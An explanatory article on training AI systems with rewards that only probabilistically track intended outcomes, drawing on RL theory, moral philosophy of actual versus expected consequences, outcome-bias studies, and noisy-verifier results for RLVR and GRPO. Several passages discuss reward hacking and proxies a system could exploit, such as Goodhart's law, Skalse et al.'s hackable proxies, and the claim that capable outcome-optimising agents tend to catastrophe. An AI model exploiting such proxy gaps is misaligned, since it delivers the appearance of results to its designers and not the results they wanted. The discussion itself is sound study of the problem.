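# Reward signals that track expected outcomes only probabilistically

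## What is a reward that tracks an outcome only probabilistically?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a training procedure assigns the action a number called the reward, and the procedure adjusts the system so that actions that earned a high reward become more likely. Designers choose the reward to stand for a result they want, such as a working internet connection or a correct program. Often they can't reward that result directly, so they reward something that usually accompanies it. For example, a customer who clicks "solved" at the end of a support chat has usually had the problem solved. But some customers click just to close the window, and many whose problem was solved leave without clicking.

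A reward tracks the intended outcome only probabilistically when it comes more often if the outcome occurs than if it does not, but may be wrong on any single occasion. Training can still work, because reinforcement learning averages over many rewards, and the average can favor the right behavior even if a large share of the individual rewards are wrong. But if the average consistently favors the wrong behavior, more training makes things worse.

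### How reward changes behaviour

A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that gives probabilities for different actions, and training changes those probabilities. For example, when a customer complains about a slow connection, a support assistant might work through a full diagnosis in half of its conversations and suggest a restart in the other half.

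A textbook procedure for choosing between a few behaviours shows how. The system holds a number $H(a)$, the preference, for each behaviour $a$, and the policy picks behaviours with higher preferences more often. After each trial the procedure updates the preference for the behaviour it has just tried:

$$H(a) \leftarrow H(a) + \alpha\,(R-\bar R)\,(1-\pi(a))$$

Here $R$ is the reward from this trial, $\bar R$ is the average reward so far, $\pi(a)$ is the policy's probability of choosing the behaviour, and $\alpha$ is a small constant that sets the step size. A reward above the average raises the preference for the chosen behaviour and lowers the preferences for the others, and a reward below the average does the reverse. Methods for training large language models are far more elaborate, but many keep this comparison with an average.

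The rule uses only the number $R$ from the trial's result, so a reward that came by luck or by mistake moves the preference exactly as far as a deserved reward of the same size. Over thousands of trials, the effects of lucky and unlucky rewards average out, and the direction of learning comes to depend on the expected reward, which is the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities.

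In tasks that take more than one step, it helps to separate reward from value. The value of a state is the total reward the system can expect from that state onwards. A chess program typically gets a reward only for winning, so a position with a crushing attack brings no reward, but the position has a high value because it tends to lead to a win.

People's choices reflect both reward and value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant observes her. She may enjoy vegetables, in which case eating them is the reward. Or she may dislike them and eat them for the health she expects later, in which case eating them has value but no reward. Her choice looks the same either way, but the assistant should cook her more vegetables if she enjoys them and look for a healthier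 ice cream if she doesn't.

### The reward designers want and the reward they use

What the designers want is the intended outcome. Written as a function that gives every possible result a number, it is the true reward. The reward that the training actually uses is the proxy reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe the relation between them with a designer, an agent and an environment. The agent follows a policy $\pi$, the environment produces an outcome $o$ with probability $\rho(o \mid \pi)$, and the true reward for that outcome is $r^*(o)$. So the policy is worth, on average,

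$$\sum_o \rho(o \mid \pi)\, r^*(o)$$

to the designer. The agent maximises the same sum with a proxy $\hat r$ in place of $r^*$. In their running example a coding agent maintains a company's software. An outcome there is the whole trail of later prompts, incoming data and test logs, and one possible proxy is the number of unit tests passed (a unit test is a short program that checks one piece of code).

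They argue that the true reward can't be used because human preferences are too complex to write down exactly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point from an engineering perspective. In robotics or communication systems, a designer can sometimes build the reward from measured quantities such as energy use or collision rate, but the behaviour people want from a language model is hard to express as a single number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people therefore compare pairs of outputs, and a second model learns from the comparisons to score new outputs. That score serves as the reward, but it is also a proxy.

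Proxies also differ in what they evaluate. Marklund and colleagues (2026) call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, regardless of how they came about, and deontological if it evaluates the agent's actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate what people did. Both terms come from moral philosophy, but here they describe only what goes into the scoring function, so "outcome-based" and "action-based" would work equally well.

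A click on "solved" is an outcome-based reward, since it is worth the same whether the assistant traced the fault or happened to fix it with a restart. A supervisor who reads the transcript and gives the assistant marks for checking the line before recommending a new router is using an action-based reward. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a real system that works roughly this way. It trains a customer-support agent by rewarding answers that rest on the available records and cover the verified claims in human operators' replies. The training replays 4,270 past conversations, so the score depends on the answer and not on what a customer did next.

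A large advantage of outcome-based rewards is that the designer need not know how to do the task. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without having any idea how to cure it. However, such a reward permits every way of reaching the outcome, including ways nobody thought to exclude. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective of this kind tends to bring about catastrophe.

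The two types can overlap. An evaluator who scores an action by forecasting its outcome looks only at the action, but still judges it by the outcome they expect.

### Three gaps between reward and outcome

A good act can go unrewarded, or a bad one can be rewarded, because of chance events after the act, errors in measuring the outcome, or a reward based on an earlier event instead of a later one. Distinguishing these causes is useful because they have different remedies.

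Chance can weaken the link between a good choice and a good result even when the reward is accurate. Suppose that designers reward a navigation app for getting the driver home early. The app picks the road that is fastest on nine evenings out of ten, but this evening a lorry overturns on it ten minutes later. The reward is low, and accurately so, because the driver arrived late. In the notation above, the looseness is in $\rho$, and better measurement would not remove it.

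Measurement error affects $\hat r$. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained at Meta partly on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a chatbot's replies. The paper uses the heart as a practical proxy and does not claim to optimise satisfaction itself. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart. The training data count every other message as a zero, though presumably many of those messages satisfied their readers. Each satisfying message counted as a zero is a false negative, a reward withheld although the system achieved the outcome. A false positive is a reward given although the system did not achieve the outcome, such as a heart for a warm goodbye after a useless answer.

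The errors are also unevenly distributed. Users tend not to react well to refusals, even correct ones, and Han and colleagues found that their learned reward sometimes penalised valid refusals as a result. A tendency to withhold hearts from correct refusals is tied to a particular behaviour, unlike a heart that happens to be missing from a good recipe.

In the remaining case, the measurement may be accurate, but the event it records comes before the outcome that matters. Marklund and colleagues, in the paper with Alice in it, imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. In exposure therapy, the patient faces a thought that triggers a compulsion, such as washing their hands, and resists it, at first for perhaps a minute and over time for longer. Designers might learn a reward from choices between transcripts of professional therapy sessions. The paper argues that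 such a reward would probably credit the short abstentions themselves. A minute of abstention is measured correctly, but it is a means to the cure. It has high value as long as the rest of the treatment follows, and the reward is given whether or not it does.

Real signals usually combine several of these. Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because it correlates with later use of the chatbot. In their regression, users whose first-day share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The heart is thus a noisy measure of a user's current satisfaction and an early proxy for whether they will come back, which also depends on many things that no reply could influence.

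### The assistant and the "solved" button

In an invented example, a company trains a support assistant with a reward of 1 if the customer clicks "solved" and 0 otherwise. The assistant can do a careful repair, diagnosing the fault before it changes anything, which fixes 70% of problems. It can also do a quick repair, suggesting the most common remedy and moving on, which fixes 40%. Customers click "solved" in 80% of fixed cases and 10% of unfixed ones, whichever repair they got.

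The expected reward for a careful repair is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. For a quick repair it is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38. Out of 100 conversations of each type, the average counts are:

| Behaviour | Fixed, click | Fixed, no click | Not fixed, click | Not fixed, no click | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful repair | 56 | 14 | 3 | 27 | 0.59 |
| Quick repair | 32 | 8 | 6 | 54 | 0.38 |

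The button is wrong in 17 of the 100 careful repairs (14 false negatives and 3 false positives) and in 14 of the 100 quick ones. Careful repair, the better behaviour, still earns more reward even though the button is wrong about it slightly more often.

Single comparisons are much less reliable than the averages. In about 16% of random pairs of one careful and one quick conversation (0.38 × 0.41), the quick repair gets the click and the careful one does not, so the reward favours the worse behaviour. Most of this happens because careful repairs sometimes fail where quick ones succeed, and has little to do with the button. Even if customers clicked in every fixed case and never otherwise, the quick repair would still come out ahead in 12% of pairs (0.4 × 0.3).

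If the assistant starts by using both repairs equally often, the average reward in the update rule is 0.485. A click after a careful repair exceeds that average by 0.515, and a missing click falls short of it by 0.485. Weighted by how often each happens, the net push towards careful repair is 0.59 × 0.515 − 0.41 × 0.485 = 0.105, before scaling by the step size. The same calculation for quick repair gives −0.105. The preference for careful repair therefore tends to grow, even though 41 of every 100 careful repairs get no click and so reduce it. As the assistant shifts towards careful repair, the average reward rises but stays below 0.59 while any quick repairs remain, so the net push still favours careful repair.

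Because of the errors, the two behaviours differ by only 0.21 in expected reward, though they differ by 0.30 in how often they fix the problem. The ratio of these differences, 0.7, equals the click rate in fixed cases minus the click rate in unfixed ones, which statisticians call Youden's index.

The example includes chance and measurement error but not the problem of early events, because "fixed" here means fixed for good. A real support desk cannot assume that, since a customer can click on Monday and return on Thursday with the same fault. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* accounts for this in its evaluation by measuring the share of conversations that close without a human operator and monitoring repeat contact separately, because a closed conversation is not necessarily a resolved one.

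The proxy and the true reward therefore rank the two repairs in the same order. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders by expected total reward. In one of their examples, a household robot's owner cares equally about a clean attic, a clean bedroom and a clean kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but not hackable, because it never reverses the true ranking of two cleaning plans. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, and the owner ends up with one clean room when two were possible.

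The "solved" button passes this test, at least while the assistant has only two repairs to choose from, because the set-up made the error random, meaning that customers click wrongly at the same rates whatever the assistant did. Real customers may not behave like that, and Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with its target once someone optimises it, is a reason to expect trouble. When does the better behaviour still earn the higher expected reward?

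## Should an act be judged by what happened or by what could be expected?

In the support example, careful repair is better on average, but it sometimes fails where a quick repair would have worked. Someone reviewing one of those conversations could say that the assistant chose well and was unlucky, or that it chose wrongly because the quick repair would have solved the problem. Moral philosophers have argued over these two verdicts for more than a century, mostly using examples of people whose sensible acts turn out badly.

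### Actual and expected consequences

Consequentialism is the view that only consequences determine whether an act is right. Objective consequentialists hold that an act is right if no alternative would actually have turned out better. Subjective consequentialists hold that an act is right if no alternative has a higher expected value. Like expected reward, expected value is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

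In *Subjective Rightness* (2010), Holly Smith uses two invented cases to distinguish these standards. After a plane hits a skyscraper, a security guard, Tom, sends the office workers down the stairs because he believes the lifts are about to fail. The stairs take too long and everyone dies, although the lifts would have carried them to safety. Another guard, Joan, also expects the lifts to fail, but she sends the employees of her ex-husband's firm to them because she has a grudge against him. They all survive. Tom's act was wrong and Joan's was right if we judge by the outcome, but the reverse is true if we judge by what each of them believed.

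Smith reports that Bertrand Russell, W. D. Ross and others responded by distinguishing two senses of "right". An act is objectively right if it is the best act in the actual circumstances, and subjectively right if it is the most appropriate given what the agent believes about them. She points out that people who reject consequentialism need the distinction too, because someone who thinks it is always wrong to convict an innocent person can still be mistaken about whether a particular defendant is innocent.

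Peter Railton (1984) used the distinction for a different purpose in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, which asked whether consequentialist theories defeat themselves by estranging people from their own commitments and from each other. The worry is that a good utilitarian would always be calculating. But a person can meet an objective standard without calculating anything, and can also do what the evidence favours out of habit or affection. The label "subjective consequentialism" is therefore slightly misleading, because it can mean that people should consciously work out expected values, or only that they should do what their evidence supports, however they come to choose it. Only the second is an alternative to objective consequentialism as a standard of rightness.

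Judging an act by what could be expected also requires deciding whose expectations count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* illustrates the options with a family and some rotten meat. The father feeds his children a bad hamburger because he isn't paying attention, and they fall ill. He did wrong if foreseeable consequences count, but not if only the consequences he foresaw count. The mother notices the rot but doesn't want to buy more meat, so she serves it and hopes for the best. She foresaw the danger, so she did wrong unless only intended consequences count. Their son knows too little about food to see any risk when he gives the meat to his little sister. He could not have foreseen her illness, even though it was objectively likely.

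### The doctor with three drugs

In 1991, the philosopher Frank Jackson devised a case that challenges the objective standard more than Tom's does. In Fred Feldman's retelling, a doctor, Jill, can give one of three drugs to her patient John, who has a nasty disease. Drug A will certainly relieve the disease but not completely cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which.

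With illustrative values of 10 for a complete cure, 8 for partial relief and −1,000 for death, and with B and C equally likely to be the cure, her options look like this:

| Drug | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 10 | −1,000 | −495 |
| C | −1,000 | 10 | −495 |

Drug A has by far the highest expected value, and almost anyone would say that Jill should prescribe it. But B would be better if B is the cure, and C would be better if C is the cure. So Jill knows before she writes the prescription that A is objectively wrong, but she doesn't know which of the other two is objectively right. The exact numbers matter little. With these values, B has a higher expected value than A only if Jill is more than 99.8% sure that B is the cure.

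Tom's excuse does not apply to Jill. G. E. Moore, an early defender of the objective standard, concluded (as Smith summarises him) that the act with the best consequences is right, even if the person who did it expected bad ones and deserves blame for choosing it. Similarly, an objectivist can say that Tom acted wrongly but deserves no blame, because he believed he was doing the right thing. Jill, however, deserves no blame even though she deliberately does something she knows to be objectively wrong.

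Smith makes a related argument with a third guard, Pete, who is unsure rather than mistaken. Pete thinks people have a 20% chance of surviving in the lifts, which may fail before they reach the ground, and a 50% chance of getting out in time by the stairs. He picks the stairs, and everyone dies. He never believed that the stairs were objectively right, since he didn't know which route would save anyone. Smith concludes that we need the idea of subjective rightness to explain why Pete chose well.

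Most objectivists reply that the standard of rightness is separate from the method of deciding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers don't calculate forces before they swing. Similarly, an investment is good if its total return is high, but a sensible way to choose investments may be to buy an index fund (a fund that holds a whole market's shares). Jill's choice closely resembles buying the fund. The buyer can be practically certain that some single share will do better, but buys the fund because they can't tell which one. On this account, Jill is blameless because she followed a good method, but the right act was to give John the drug that would have cured him.

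The reply is consistent, but it leaves the objective standard with little role in guiding most decisions. When Jill asks what she ought to do, "give him whichever drug will cure him" doesn't help her. An objectivist might answer that a colleague who knew that B was the cure should tell her to give B, and that Jill would be grateful, so she must have been asking about the facts. But a subjective consequentialist can agree with this, because the colleague's information changes Jill's evidence and so the expected values. A harmless test that identified the cure would raise the value of her best plan from 8 to 10. Some theorists therefore propose to drop objective rightness and judge acts only by the agent's beliefs.

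However, expected value has its own practical problems. Utilitarians often turn to it when critics object that nobody can work out which act will have the best results, but Feldman argues that this does not answer the objection. He may be right. Jackson's case has three options and a handful of outcomes, but a real doctor would have to list every treatment and every result of each, then assign each result a probability and a value. That may be harder than guessing which treatment will work best.

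### Consequences that nobody can foresee

The consequences of Jill's choice also don't end with John's recovery or death. If he lives, he may have children and grandchildren. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used this point to argue against consequentialism, in what philosophers call the cluelessness objection. Even minor acts change who meets whom and when, which changes who is later born. Most of an act's effects therefore lie in a future that nobody can estimate. If rightness depends on all of those effects, people seem to have almost no idea which acts are right.

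The usual answer is that the unknown effects balance out. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a parent tortures and kills his children. The children might have grown up to be mass murderers, so he may have made the world better. But they were at least as likely to grow up to cure serious diseases, and much more likely to live ordinary happy lives. Observers therefore have good reason to think the killing was wrong, without tracing its effects through the centuries.

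This answer helps the subjective consequentialist more than the objective one. Suppose that the difference in value between two acts is

$$D = N + R$$

where $N$ is the near, foreseeable difference and $R$ is the difference in everything remote. If good and bad remote effects are equally likely, $R$ is zero on average and the difference in expected value is just $N$. The actual difference, however, includes whatever $R$ turns out to be. Say that $N$ is 1, in favour of the first act, and that $R$ follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1,000. Then the first act has about a 50.04% chance of being better in fact. A subjective consequentialist can be confident that it is right, while an objective consequentialist can hardly do better than toss a coin.

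Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that the balancing sometimes fails. It works if there is no more reason to expect good remote effects from one act than from another. But a charity that prevents children from dying may also change the size of the future population. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Then the average of $R$ isn't zero, and people may have no idea whether it is positive or negative. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and it affects subjective consequentialism too.

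Alan Hájek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, thinks that objective consequentialism has an even worse problem at its foundations. To say that an act had the best outcome, one must say what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and Hájek doubts that such claims are sound. He considers three ways to rescue the view. The first counts only short-term consequences, described without too much detail. The second replaces actual consequences with objective probabilities. The third uses subjective or evidential probabilities, and anyone who accepts it is in effect a subjective consequentialist.

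Counting only short-term consequences would make acts much easier to judge, but it would excuse someone who buries waste in drums that will predictably leak in a hundred years. The law often uses a different limit and stops tracing an act's consequences where another person's free choice or a coincidence intervenes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone gives a friend a set of steak knives. Their pattern reminds her of something terrible her husband did, and she stabs him to death. Most people would not call the death a consequence of the gift. The entry describes this kind of limit as worth exploring but far from traditional consequentialism, which counts everything that would not have happened without the act.

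### Moral luck and outcome bias

If an act's rightness depends on what could be expected, two people who take the same risk with the same information should get the same verdict. In practice they often don't. Suppose two equally reckless drivers speed through a red light, and one of them hits a child. The law punishes that driver more severely, and most people blame that driver more.

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem moral luck in a pair of papers in 1976. Nagel observed that people agree no one deserves blame for what lies outside their control, yet they blame a careless driver more if he hits a child, even though he doesn't control whether a child steps into the road. Williams discussed a painter, loosely modelled on Gauguin, who abandons his family for his art. Williams argued that the painter can justify that choice to himself only if the paintings succeed, which he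 can't know when he leaves. Nagel also gave an example of luck in a person's circumstances, a German who committed atrocities under the Nazis but would have led a harmless life if he had emigrated a few years earlier.

People may blame the unlucky driver more because they think results matter morally, or because knowing the result distorts their view of the decision. These explanations are hard to distinguish if the judges don't know what the driver knew, because the accident might then be evidence of worse driving. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) avoided this problem by giving participants all the information the decision-maker had, so the result gave no further evidence about the quality of the decision. Baron and Hershey called any effect the result still had on participants' judgments an outcome bias.

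In Baron and Hershey's initial experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and extend his life by five years, but 8% of patients died from the surgery. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated that decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man died. Across all matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. Seven of the last eight participants, when asked, said the outcome should not matter. Four of the eight also said they had ignored it, but all four had rated the successes higher.

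The students may have doubted that they had all the facts about the patient, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with bets settled by a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know about the odds. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Even when he took the sure $200, they rated his choice higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

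A further experiment paired better decisions with worse outcomes. Each of 111 students read about a fellow student who drew cards on behalf of both of them, with $20 each for a red card. In one version, the fellow student drew first from a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards and then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching is sensible after a black card but a mistake after a red one, which is a reason to think that the mystery deck has plenty of red cards. So the student who lost twice had made better decisions than the one who won twice. Yet among those who read about two wins, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Among those who read about two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

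These samples were small, but the central result has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 participants, each of whom saw only one version of the story. Ratings for success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, more than in the original study. A larger gap was to be expected, because many of Baron and Hershey's students saw both versions, remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Among participants who said outcomes should not count, the gap was still 0.64 standard deviations, though with a wide margin of error (0.21 to 1.08).

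These findings weaken the argument that we should judge acts by their results because doing so feels natural. Many people who judge this way also believe they shouldn't. The findings don't refute objective consequentialism, though, because participants rated the quality of the thinking, and an objectivist can agree that Tom thought well.

### Praise and blame as incentives

In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik judges praise and blame by their consequences, chiefly their effects on what people do next, without asking what anyone deserves. For example, a woman might make her sick rabbit worse by giving it too many pills. On Tomasik's view, one should scold her if that will make her read the label next time, and console her if scolding would only make her less able to look after the rabbit.

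Tomasik's main example is a doctor called Bob who has two procedures to choose from. Option A causes 10 minutes of pain for certain. Option B causes none with probability 0.9 and 20 minutes with probability 0.1, so its expected pain is 2 minutes. Bob chooses B, and the patient has 20 minutes of pain. We should still praise the decision, because B will be better if the same choice comes up again. Over 100 patients, B causes about 200 minutes of pain and A causes 1,000. A judge who blamed Bob after each bad result would blame him about ten times and might push him towards A.

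This fits objective consequentialism surprisingly well. A consequentialist of either kind can say that the judge should praise whichever choice it does the most good to praise, usually the one with the best expected value. The judge rewards good forecasts in order to get better actual results in future.

However, it is a theory of when to praise and blame, and a poor theory of right and wrong. The philosopher Alastair Norcross imagines Agnes, who has always done as much good as she could and has never caused a misfortune. Punishing her as a scapegoat might still do more good than sparing her, but it would be absurd to conclude that she had done wrong. Tomasik accepts the objection and replies that he cares less about defining "wrong" than about what works. His reply seems fair for designing incentives, but not for deciding whether Agnes deserves her punishment.

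### When the result is the better evidence

Bob's case is easy to judge because everyone knows the odds. Usually the judge has to work out what the agent could have foreseen, and the agent may be the only person who knows. A surgeon whose patient has died has a strong motive to say that the warning signs were faint. Judging surgeons by what they actually foresaw also gives them an incentive not to look for warning signs, as with the father who didn't inspect the hamburger. Judging them by what a careful person would have foreseen removes that incentive, but the judge must then reconstruct the careful person's view after the fact.

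People are bad at judging an act by what could be expected once they know what happened. Fischhoff found in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) that people who learned how an event had turned out gave that result a higher probability in retrospect. They were largely unaware of the effect, and overestimated what they would have known without being told. This hindsight bias differs from outcome bias, in which the result changes people's judgment of a decision even when they know the probabilities. Both can work against a surgeon in a malpractice case. One remedy is to have someone judge the decision before they learn the result, but this is hard to do in lawsuits, which seldom begin until something has gone wrong.

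Baron and Hershey themselves say that results can be fair evidence. A bad result may reveal something about what the decision-maker knew, and that evidence is especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. With no other information, it is reasonable to suspect a bad decision behind a space shuttle accident.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 decisions to operate are careless, and that patients die after 20% of the careless decisions and 8% of the careful ones. Then 20 deaths follow careless decisions and 72 follow careful ones. A death raises the probability that the decision was careless from 10% to about 22%, which is enough to justify an inquiry. But a judge who blamed the surgeon for carelessness after every death would be wrong nearly four times out of five. If the judge already knows that the decision was careful, the death is no evidence of carelessness.

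In 1992 Hershey and Baron argued that research on judgement by outcomes had failed to establish that it is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. The plain form of that fallacy is to infer from "bad decisions lead to bad results" that "this bad result came from a bad decision". A bad result doesn't prove that the decision was bad, but it can be a sound reason to raise the probability that it was, provided that bad results are more common after bad decisions. The surgical figures are an example of how small that change may be.

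Tomasik adds a reason to attach some penalty to the result itself. The driver who hit the child may have been the more reckless of the two, perhaps because she never looked at the road. But even if she wasn't, a driver who had already decided to run the light would have little legal reason to watch for pedestrians if the only penalty were a fine for running it. A penalty for hitting someone gives drivers that reason, and encourages precautions that no rule about red lights mentions and no police officer could observe.

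The case for judging by results also gets stronger as the number of decisions grows. At the rates above, a surgeon who always decides carelessly would lose about 40 patients in 200 operations, while one who always decides carefully would lose about 16. Chance would seldom close a gap that wide, so a judge could tell the two apart without asking what either had foreseen. This works only if their patients are equally ill. A surgeon judged only by deaths can also improve the figures by turning away the sickest patients.

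## Does chance in the reward spoil learning?

Random errors in a reward slow learning down but leave the better behaviour ahead, as long as the reward comes more often after success than after failure. Suppose that behaviour $b$ achieves the intended outcome with probability $P(b)$. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the chance of a reward when the outcome occurs, and FPR, the false positive rate, the chance of a reward when it does not. The expected reward for $b$ is then

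$$E[R \mid b] = \text{TPR}\cdot P(b) + \text{FPR}\cdot\big(1-P(b)\big) = \text{FPR} + J\cdot P(b)$$

where $J$ is Youden's index, TPR minus FPR.

If both rates are the same for every behaviour, FPR adds the same amount to each expected reward, so it doesn't affect the differences between them. $J$ scales those differences. When $J$ is positive, the behaviours stay in their true order. When it is zero, they all earn the same expected reward, and when it is negative, the order reverses. For the "solved" button, where $J$ is 0.7, the formula gives the same expected rewards as before, 0.59 for careful repair and 0.38 for quick repair.

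Even very large error rates can leave the ranking of the two repairs correct. If 5% of customers with a fixed fault clicked the button, and 1% of the others did, 95% of the successes would go unrecorded, but the better repair would still earn more on average. However, the error rates must be the same for both repairs. Customers might click more readily after a quick repair, perhaps because it took less of their time. If more than 45% of customers whose fault remained after a quick repair clicked, quick repair would earn more than 0.59 on average and training would favour it.

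### What noise costs in data

Noise means that it takes more trials to see which behaviour is better. A common rule of thumb is to wait until the difference between two averages is twice its standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance puts into it. For two success rates $P_1$ and $P_2$, this takes about

$$n = \frac{4\,\big[P_1(1-P_1)+P_2(1-P_2)\big]}{(P_1-P_2)^2}$$

trials of each behaviour. If the company could see directly whether each fault was fixed, it would need 4 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.30² = 20 conversations of each type. Through clicks, it needs 4 × (0.242 + 0.236) / 0.21², or about 43.

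The button therefore roughly doubles the number of conversations needed, which is a mild increase. But the formula squares the difference in click rates, $J$, so the number rises quickly as the signal weakens. If 50% of customers with a fixed fault clicked and 40% of the others did, $J$ would be 0.1 and the company would need about 2,200 conversations of each type.

Luck is a bigger problem in long tasks. Training for language models often applies a single reward for the whole answer to every word in it. Suppose a support conversation involves thirty choices, and one early question raises the chance of a fix from 50% to 52%. You can learn almost nothing about that question from one conversation, because the other twenty-nine choices and luck also affect the result. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. By the formula above, detecting the benefit would take about 5,000 conversations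 with the question and 5,000 without it, or about 10,000 of each if the reward comes from the button. Averaging still solves the problem in principle, but along the way training will have lowered the probability of a good choice thousands of times because something else went wrong.

### Learning probabilities from single events

A reward based on one realised event can even teach a system to give honest probabilities, although no single event shows what the probability was. The Brier score does this by penalising a forecast $f$ by $(f-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event with probability 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecast of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.30. In general, the expected penalty for an event of probability $p$ is

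$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The first term comes from the event's own uncertainty, and no forecast can reduce it. The second is zero only if the forecast equals the true probability.

The overconfident forecaster does better on 70% of individual questions, with a penalty of 0 against 0.09. The honest forecaster wins on average because its penalty is much smaller on the other 30%. By the two-standard-error rule, it takes about 37 questions of this kind to tell them apart. Training would teach the system to exaggerate if the penalty were simply the distance between the forecast and the result, because a forecast of 1 would then have an expected penalty of 0.30, while an honest 0.7 would have 0.42.

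Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used the Brier score to train a 14-billion-parameter language model on more than 100,000 resolved forecasting questions, most of them synthetic. On held-out questions from a prediction market, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.19, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Its score roughly matched that of o1, a much larger OpenAI model. It was also better calibrated than o1, meaning that events it called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time.

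Errors in the record of what happened do more damage to forecasts than to a choice between behaviours, because random error changes the probabilities but preserves the order of the behaviours. If the support company used clicks as its record of which faults were fixed, the best-scoring forecast for a careful repair would be 59%, the chance of a click, when the true chance of a fix is 70%.

### When the checker makes mistakes

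Researchers have studied noisy rewards closely in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the usual way to train language models on maths and programming. In RLVR, an automatic verifier marks each answer 1 or 0, for example by comparing it with an answer key, running unit tests on it or using another language model to judge it.

Verifiers produce both false negatives and false positives. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of verifiers. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, one rule-based checker had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives. A language model used as the verifier had a false negative rate of 16.2% and a false positive rate of 33.6%. The values of $J$ are about 0.90 and 0.50. Both are positive, so a model trained with either verifier would learn the right thing if the verifier's errors were random.

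Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how such errors affect a widely used training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each question, the model writes several answers and the verifier marks them. Like the simple update rule for the two repairs, the procedure then compares each mark with an average, here the group's, but it also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the marks vary. If $p$ is the probability that the model answers a given question wrongly, then in the simplest case it changes over training time $t$ as

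$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

$\eta$ sets the step size, $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $J/\sigma(p)$ is the average gap between the scores of right and wrong answers after dividing by $\sigma(p)$. While the model gets the question right sometimes and wrong sometimes, everything except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether $p$ tends to rise or fall. Wrong answers die out if $J$ is above zero and take over if it is below. If $J$ is exactly zero, the model drifts at random. If the model never produces a right answer, it has none to reinforce, so $p$ stays at 1.

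The title refers to the conclusion that noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with $J$ at 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. That estimate is fair for the middle of training, but their analysis shows that the gap can widen later. The probability of a wrong answer eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ with a perfect verifier, but only in proportion to $1/t$ if the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers. In that case, ten times as much training cuts the remaining errors to a tenth instead of a hundredth.

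They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems. They flipped the results of the unit tests at random, at rates they chose, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems at the first attempt. The results after training were:

| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved | Change in points |
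|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

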